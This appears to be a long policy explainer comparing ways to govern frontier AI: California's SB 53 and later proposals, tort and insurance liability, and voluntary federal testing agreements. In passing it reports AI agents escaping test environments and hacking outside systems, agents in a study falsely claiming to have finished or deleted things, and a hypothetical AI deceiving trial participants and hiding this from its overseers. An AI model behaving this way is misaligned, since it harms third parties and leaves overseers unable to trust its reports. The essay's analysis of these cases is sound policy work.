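In August, Alder loosens one of its thresholds. It must publish the new framework within 30 days and give its reasons, but again it needs nobody's approval. An engineer responsible for managing these risks believes the change creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, and she tells the attorney general. If she has reasonable cause for that belief, Alder can't lawfully punish her. She could also have used the anonymous internal channel Alder must provide.

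Alder must review its framework at least once a year. If it broke a commitment in the framework, the attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a company of similar size €15 million, or about 3%.

### Enforcing rules that developers write

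The weak point is that Alder wrote the rules it has to follow. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of principles for AI governance and finds only partial or vague agreement. It says the law provides "disclosure of intentions", while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It judges that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because it included mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

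*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) makes the related complaint that the bill legally binds companies to their commitments but gives the state no systematic way to find out whether they keep them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

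The arrangement can also reward vagueness. A company that promises to "consider appropriate testing" takes on much less legal risk than one that promises to run a named test before every release, because others can check whether the named test was run. SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but it sets no standard for how demanding the content must be.

Supporters can answer that developers have more reason to keep a promise once the state can enforce it. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own policy by skipping a safety test risked bad publicity. It now risks a penalty as well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Publication also lets anyone compare what a company promised with what it did, so officials don't have to find every breach themselves.

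On 14 September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

The complaint is about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also committed to giving the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the system cards contained a tier.

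OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and had given Astra the highest risk rating for hacking. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer works better for hacking than for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it can't substitute for the newer framework there. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them or never assigned them. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own framework; if it did, the transparency reports may have lacked a summary that the law requires. A court could still accept OpenAI's reading that the newer framework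 mainly describes work the company does under the older one.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI two months later. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, but it mentions no claim under SB 53. If a court agreed with the Midas Project on all three releases and treated each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

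The episode supports the claim that publication helps outsiders find discrepancies. The Midas Project could make its case within two weeks of Astra's release because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing. The episode is weaker evidence that the state will then enforce those commitments.

### How much California can verify

*Trust but Verify* describes the approach behind SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, while ARI sees no systematic way to do so. The text of the law mostly supports ARI's view. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and they can penalise a developer for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer prepares all these documents, and SB 53 gives officials no right to run a model or examine the logs of its agents.

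The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, but Bonta's lawsuit alleges that these produced little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the complaint's claims that OpenAI answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and that it withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

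In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to strengthen outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Later that month, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the two laws and recommend further changes by mid-November.

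### California's recommendations of November 2026

The state published the resulting 85-page report on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists many of the details. The table compares the proposals with the California and New York laws.

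| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The state sets a minimum |
| Independent checks | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order it | No state power to order it | The state could order it |

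Under the recommendations, California would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or lacked expertise. The state would consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers couldn't pick their own. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

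Other proposals deal with recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. The disclosure requirement follows the original logic of SB 53. If a company reported that automated research had grown from 5% to 40% of its computing power within a year, officials would have a reason to investigate further before deciding on a cap. The cap goes well beyond disclosure, as does the power to order a shutdown.

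Supporters of evidence-first lawmaking expected the rules to become stricter as governments learned more, and California proposed stricter rules less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. But the governor's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The public learned of such incidents from AI companies, victims of the incidents, independent researchers and government testers, according to GovAI, and the best-known one fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Such a law produces only the evidence its drafters thought to require, and in 2025 they mainly required reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophes.

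The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He also said he would issue an order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing. He was about to leave office, and a new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, had called the report "a starting point" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Becerra, rather than Newsom, would probably decide whether to call a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately.

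## The case for leaving it to liability and the courts

Supporters of liability expect mistakes like the gap in SB 53's reporting rules whenever officials try to predict what will go wrong. These supporters would make developers pay for any kind of harm their models cause and let each company choose its own precautions. A developer knows its models better than any official does, and the prospect of paying large damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

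Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever is legally responsible and claim compensation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI, since some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to developers already.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI policy should be built around tort law. He treats AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. Governments can tax some externalities directly, such as carbon dioxide emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, by contrast, Weil thinks it is hard to say beforehand how much danger a training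 decision adds, but often possible afterwards to trace harm to a model and the companies behind it. He would therefore hold those companies liable once harm happens.

He also argues that regulation works well for getting companies to adopt known safety practices but does a poor job of getting them to look for better ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a company that follows every known practice may still cause a disaster. If it expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to look for methods no regulator has thought of.

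Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that the general law of tort, contract and fraud rarely needs new rules for new technology. He writes that legislators can't gather the detailed, changing information they would need, that the largest technology companies tend to shape the rules, and that agencies are slow to update them. Weil shares the doubts about regulators but wants legislatures to rewrite liability law, because he thinks the existing rules would be too lenient on developers.

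### Negligence and the Hand formula

Weil regards negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as the only route to compensation that current American law clearly offers for AI harms in general.

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947, in a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A precaution is required when B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

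Suppose a developer, Birch, tests how well its agents can hack. Each year there is a 5% chance that an agent breaks into another company's systems and does $100 million of damage. Better isolation of the test machines would cut the chance to 1%, preventing 4% × $100 million = $4 million of expected harm a year. If the isolation costs $2 million, Birch is negligent if it doesn't install it. If it costs $6 million, Birch can reasonably do without it, and the victim of a break-in bears the loss.

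Courts rarely have such figures, and often look at what similar companies do. They also tend to ask a narrow question. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that does all the standard testing will probably not be liable if someone still gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. A court is unlikely to ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

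### Strict liability

People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger are liable for the harm that results even if they were careful, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way, which would significantly extend existing law.

Strict liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Suppose Birch installs the $2 million isolation. Its tests still carry a 1% chance each year of a $100 million loss to outsiders, which is an expected harm of $1 million a year. Under negligence, Birch pays none of this because it took reasonable care. If the tests are worth $2.5 million a year to Birch, it makes $0.5 million after paying for the isolation and keeps testing. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining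 harm and would lose $0.5 million a year on average. It would then run fewer tests, find a safer method or stop.

Stopping could be the wrong result if Birch's tests also helped other companies fix $3 million worth of security flaws, because society would then be better off with the tests. Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than let developers impose risks on others for free. But officials would then have to decide which AI work benefits the public and how much to pay for it, and relying on liability was supposed to avoid such judgments.

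Weil adds that strict liability would be easier for courts to apply, because they wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. According to Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), many tort scholars favour strict liability because AI decisions are so opaque that victims will ordinarily struggle to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld objects that this argument ignores what people pay to insure against injury. To use invented figures, if strict liability prevented $10 of expected harm per person each year but added $30 to the cost of insuring against that harm, the people it should protect would each be $20 worse off.

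In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue argues that businesses should be strictly liable (liable without fault) only in some cases. It depends on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser should be strictly liable for botching a trade but not for losses from a market crash, which hit many clients at once and which the adviser can't control. A break-in by an AI agent during a test looks like a better candidate for strict liability, since the developer controls the test and the damage so far has been small enough to insure.

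### Defective design and failure to warn

Product liability concerns what a company sells. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have made it safer at an acceptable cost. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, a court applying the first test might ask whether the developer could cheaply have made it end such conversations and show a helpline.

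A well-designed product can still be defective if the seller fails to warn of a foreseeable danger. Suppose a developer knows that its coding agent sometimes deletes files when a customer asks it to tidy a folder. A short warning would take little effort and would let customers make backups first.

American courts have long disagreed about when software counts as a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers it. Product liability also normally requires someone to have sold or distributed the product. Someone harmed by an unreleased research prototype, such as the one in the Hugging Face intrusion, would therefore have trouble bringing a product liability claim.

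### Punitive damages for near misses

These rules all make a company pay for harm after it happens, but some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this size. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a developer whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims' families.

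Weil proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts already sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. He would have courts award them whenever a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so the expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

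The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if every deployment of this kind leads to such a lawsuit. If one in ten did, developers would pay an average of $200 million per deployment for a $2 billion risk, and courts would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference.

Near misses therefore have to be common for this approach to work. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If developers and their insurers could pay at most a hypothetical $5 billion in one case, punitive damages could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $50 billion. Weil suggests that if near misses are too rare, governments might have to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

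Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award them, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in AI cases. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice. But a legislature can't override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

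The jury's 0.2% is also hard to justify. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and if the true figure were 0.02%, the award should be $200 million. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, who face the same uncertainty earlier. But a regulator who overestimates a danger can relax the rule later, while a developer would still have to pay the $2 billion if the jury's estimate was too high.

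Developers might also learn to prevent the warning signs without preventing the catastrophe. A company could train a model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits but leave it just as likely to deceive people when much more is at stake. Weil accepts this point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

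Anthropic took a narrower view of liability in a 2024 letter to California legislators about SB 1047. It preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil replied that this approach could do nothing about extinction, a risk that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called a global priority. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and a power to block unsafe releases, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

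### Insolvent defendants and compulsory insurance

A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so it has the same financial reason to prevent $50 billion of damage as to prevent $500 billion. For a smaller company, that limit is much lower. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof".

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much, so it would have reason to examine the developer closely, keep watching it and insist on fixes. The policy would cover the whole company and normally run for a year, but a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it found affordable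 cover or set aside enough capital of its own. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but they wouldn't have to judge the safety of any model.

Weil compares this to American car insurance. Insurers pay for the harm that drivers cause, so they fund a research institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Electrical testing began similarly in 1894, when fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down, backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

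It is less clear how much AI risk insurers would accept. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophes as "another story". In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurability are exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect specialised AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when companies renew their policies, because they find the risks too varied and obscure to price. Both predictions could prove right, since insurers may drop AI from general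 policies and then sell separate cover for it.

For larger losses, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the fund goes towards the damage. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and, because the risk is so uncertain, add a further four to six times that amount. Developers would pay the total, 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five of them paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, about 32,000 times the larger fund.

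Weil concedes that insurance premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that can't pay for a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear law does with reactor operators. He rejects that law's cap on the industry's liability, because a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours capped strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

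### Harms that are hard to sue over

A victim has to show what caused the harm, and AI agents can leave misleading evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A court couldn't rely on an agent's account of what it did, so a plaintiff would need the underlying logs, which the developer or deployer usually holds.

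Another problem for liability is small losses spread across many people. If a faulty model costs ten million people $3 each, the total is $30 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. A class action can combine the claims if the victims' situations are similar enough. Weil notes that nobody would be entitled to sue over some other harms, such as AI-generated misinformation or interference in an election, and leaves these to other policies.

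Courts are also slow. A lawsuit can take years, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Weil answers that companies respond to the liability they expect, so legislators could set the rules in advance instead of waiting for judges to develop them. Compulsory insurance would work even faster, because a developer would pay for its risks as soon as it deployed a model.

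A developer that releases a model's weights has to take its precautions before release. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models. A company might keep a dangerous model closed to avoid such a judgment. The threat would do less to deter a small developer with few assets, or a foreign one whose assets the court can't reach. A treaty could make judgments enforceable abroad, but Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

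Liability fails when the harm is indirect. Suppose one company publishes its weights, rivals use them to catch up, and the leading developer then rushes out an unsafe model. Nobody could win a lawsuit against the first company, although its decision added to the danger. Weil says this may justify regulating open models directly. He would also keep some regulation and government help with security to protect models from hackers working for foreign states, since even a developer with every reason to stop them may be unable to.

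### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it follows certain rules or obtains a certificate. Supporters hope it will persuade developers to accept outside checks voluntarily, in exchange for more predictable legal risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) lists reduced liability for responsible developers as one benefit of the safety frameworks it proposes.

The successive versions of California's SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), differ in how much certification or an audit would help a developer in court. In an early draft, a developer that had its model certified would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, though the law firm Pillsbury notes an exception for intentional misconduct. Under a later draft, courts would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.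 Under the version that Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

Suppose an auditor approves Birch's model, which then breaks into a hospital's computers. The first draft would probably have ended the hospital's claim. The second would have let the claim continue but required the hospital to prove that Birch was careless. Now Birch can show the audit to the jury, and the hospital can argue that the audit missed the problem. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

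Weil opposes full safe harbours because a protected company need only meet the conditions for protection, even if it knows of a cheap way to make its model safer. Developers would also usually choose and pay their certifiers. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because sellers of securities could go to a competitor. Supporters reply that the government could license certifiers and remove the lenient ones. But officials would then need the expertise to judge the certifiers' work, and a lack of expertise was the reason for using private certifiers. Under California's final wording, a weak audit no longer blocks a claim, which avoids the worst of this problem but also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

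### Whether plaintiffs can get the evidence

Liability depends on evidence that developers mostly control. The Assembly committee's analysis describes most AI systems as black boxes whose workings are trade secrets, and notes that outsiders with only customer access will find them hard to test. If the hospital can't learn how Birch isolated its agents, it can't apply the Hand formula to Birch's precautions. Insurers have a similar problem when they set premiums. Even Weil would make them disclose their risk assessments and would keep public oversight for dangers that premiums don't reflect.

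Defenders of liability who want no new monitoring power can point to discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The plaintiff files a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand emails, test results and logs, and question employees under oath. A company that destroys evidence risks punishment by the court. Discovery can therefore reveal much more than an SB 53 report, and the people reading the documents have a financial stake in what they find. American states that sued tobacco companies in the 1990s used discovery to make millions of pages of internal documents public.

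Those documents emerged decades after the tobacco companies had learned that smoking was dangerous. Discovery starts only after someone knows enough to sue, and even then the judge may keep the evidence confidential or the parties may settle before anyone else sees it. Victims who haven't noticed a break-in, like those Anthropic contacted, can't sue. A law requiring developers to tell victims would solve part of this problem without inspectors, but only if the developer found the break-in.

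## The case for voluntary cooperation and no new power

Some people think governments should avoid new laws aimed at AI companies, even a duty to tell victims about a break-in. One argument is that AI changes too fast for statutes and that a country that burdens its developers will fall behind, so officials and companies should agree on tests and precautions instead. Another, based on distrust of the state, is that the law already covers fraud, hacking and injury, and that officials with a special power over AI could use it to control speech or favour some companies over others. Many people accept both arguments, but the two can conflict, because close cooperation with industry also gives officials influence over it.

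### Speed and innovation

The Trump administration has made the practical argument official policy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the White House accord of September 2026 balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate. He said this innovation includes making models safer.

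Agreements are quicker to change than statutes. The US government's testing centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and renegotiated them after the administration changed. Lawmakers drafted bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

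Long reviews could also slow companies down. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and the final order allowed 30. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra less than 90 days apart. To keep to that schedule under a 90-day review, it would have had to hand over Astra before GPT-5.6 was out.

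Delay is a good argument against long reviews but a weaker one against compulsory reviews, because a 30-day review takes 30 days whether or not the law requires it. Compulsion adds legal costs, and officials may find it harder to waive a review that serves no purpose. But under a voluntary system, a company that cooperates can lose a month to a rival that doesn't. As for falling behind other countries, China also requires security assessments of some public AI services.

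### Existing law and fear of a special power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that public promises can be enforced without a new AI law. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break the commitments they made in the White House accord. For example, if a developer told customers that an outside auditor checks its safety controls but never hired one, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, as it could with a false claim about any other product.

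Other laws cover deliberate misuse. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing federal criminal laws, including those against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, when someone uses AI to break into a computer. Prosecutors could use these laws against a criminal who sends an agent into a bank's network, but would have more trouble using them against a developer whose agent broke in without being told to. Dickinson's case for relying on general tort, contract and fraud law supports Cato's position.

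The Cato Institute's deeper worry is what a government might do with broad authority over AI. People use AI to write, learn and argue, and Cato says the First Amendment protects much of this. It warns that a president could block a model for being "too woke" and call it a safety decision. If the government doesn't have to publish its reasons, the company has little to challenge in court.

Officials could also use their power to distort competition. Executive Order 14409 lets the government help choose which outside organisations get early access to a powerful model. Cato's Juan Londoño warned that this could let officials punish companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

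Regulation can protect large companies even when officials act fairly. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does with the strictest parts of SB 53. Voluntary agreements can also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Cato notes that they had no say when the largest companies agreed on the accord, although its standards may eventually govern them.

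Cato's examples of government overreach complicate the case against new laws because they show that officials can interfere with AI companies without new ones. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 without an AI-specific statute. According to Cato, the FTC also intends to use its existing powers against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their products deceptive. Cato concludes that the government's role needs clear limits. A statute could set those limits by stating what officials may demand, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

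### Testing by agreement

The centre that tests models for the US government began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

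Its first agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the arrangement works:

- A developer gives the centre access to a model before release, often a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. Evaluators can then see what the model is able to do, instead of mainly measuring how often it refuses.
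- Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. An expert on biological weapons, for example, could use secret information to judge whether a model's answers would really help an attacker.
- The centre shares what it learns with the developer, which can then decide to fix a problem. It can also keep testing the model after release.

These forms of access are stronger than any that SB 53 gives California. But the American centre depends on the companies' consent. According to The Next Web, they can withdraw at any time, and the centre can neither subpoena documents nor stop a release. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among the five companies with agreements in May.

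The UK's AI Security Institute also gets access by agreement, as no statute entitles it to test models before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute at about the same time as its American one. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that testing helps the company learn whether its systems work as intended and stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. A company can therefore benefit directly, because government experts find problems before its customers do.

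#### What the tests have found

By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The public has seen little of this work recently. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The tests may have led companies to fix serious problems, but outsiders can't tell how often this happened or whether any company ignored a warning. In Britain, the institute's finding about the growing hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models became public. A buyer or a legislator could use it, even though the institute had no power to act on it.

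The American centre also has few resources. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA covered in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

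OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This fits the argument for cooperation, since a developer can want competent government testers. But the centre's troubles show how easily an administration can weaken a body without a permanent legal basis.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 built a more formal process on top of these agreements. Among other things, it gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, would use the tests to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model".

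The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners can then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar tools.

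Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access, so the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with the American law firm Cravath, says that the White House nearly issued an order in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would block innovation.

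The order's scope is narrow. The classified tests measure cyber capability, so a model dangerous only because it could help design a biological weapon might not qualify. The period of access also depends on a planned release. A developer could volunteer a model it meant to keep for internal research, as OpenAI did with the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but the 30-day period would have no release date to count back from.

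Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to comply, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*. The administration finished the framework in August. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a company was following the framework.

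Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but creates significant institutions. Those institutions could later serve a mandatory system. Slaughter and May's interview advises developers that taking part early may let them influence any binding rules that follow.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with a broader set of commitments. It covers how the companies supervise themselves, during training as well as after release, whereas the June order deals mainly with what a new model can do.

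ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company committed to controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether the models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess them. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

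If Anthropic had had such an auditor in April, the auditor might have noticed that machines the company believed were isolated were connected to the internet. To notice this, the auditor would have had to inspect the contractor's test environment as well as Anthropic's own systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though according to its text, turning the steps into law may later make sense. The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form. Cato likes that companies can choose their auditors without a government licensing system, but asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

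Officials and the companies set some dates at a meeting on 3 December. The table uses the White House's wording, as CNA reported it in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

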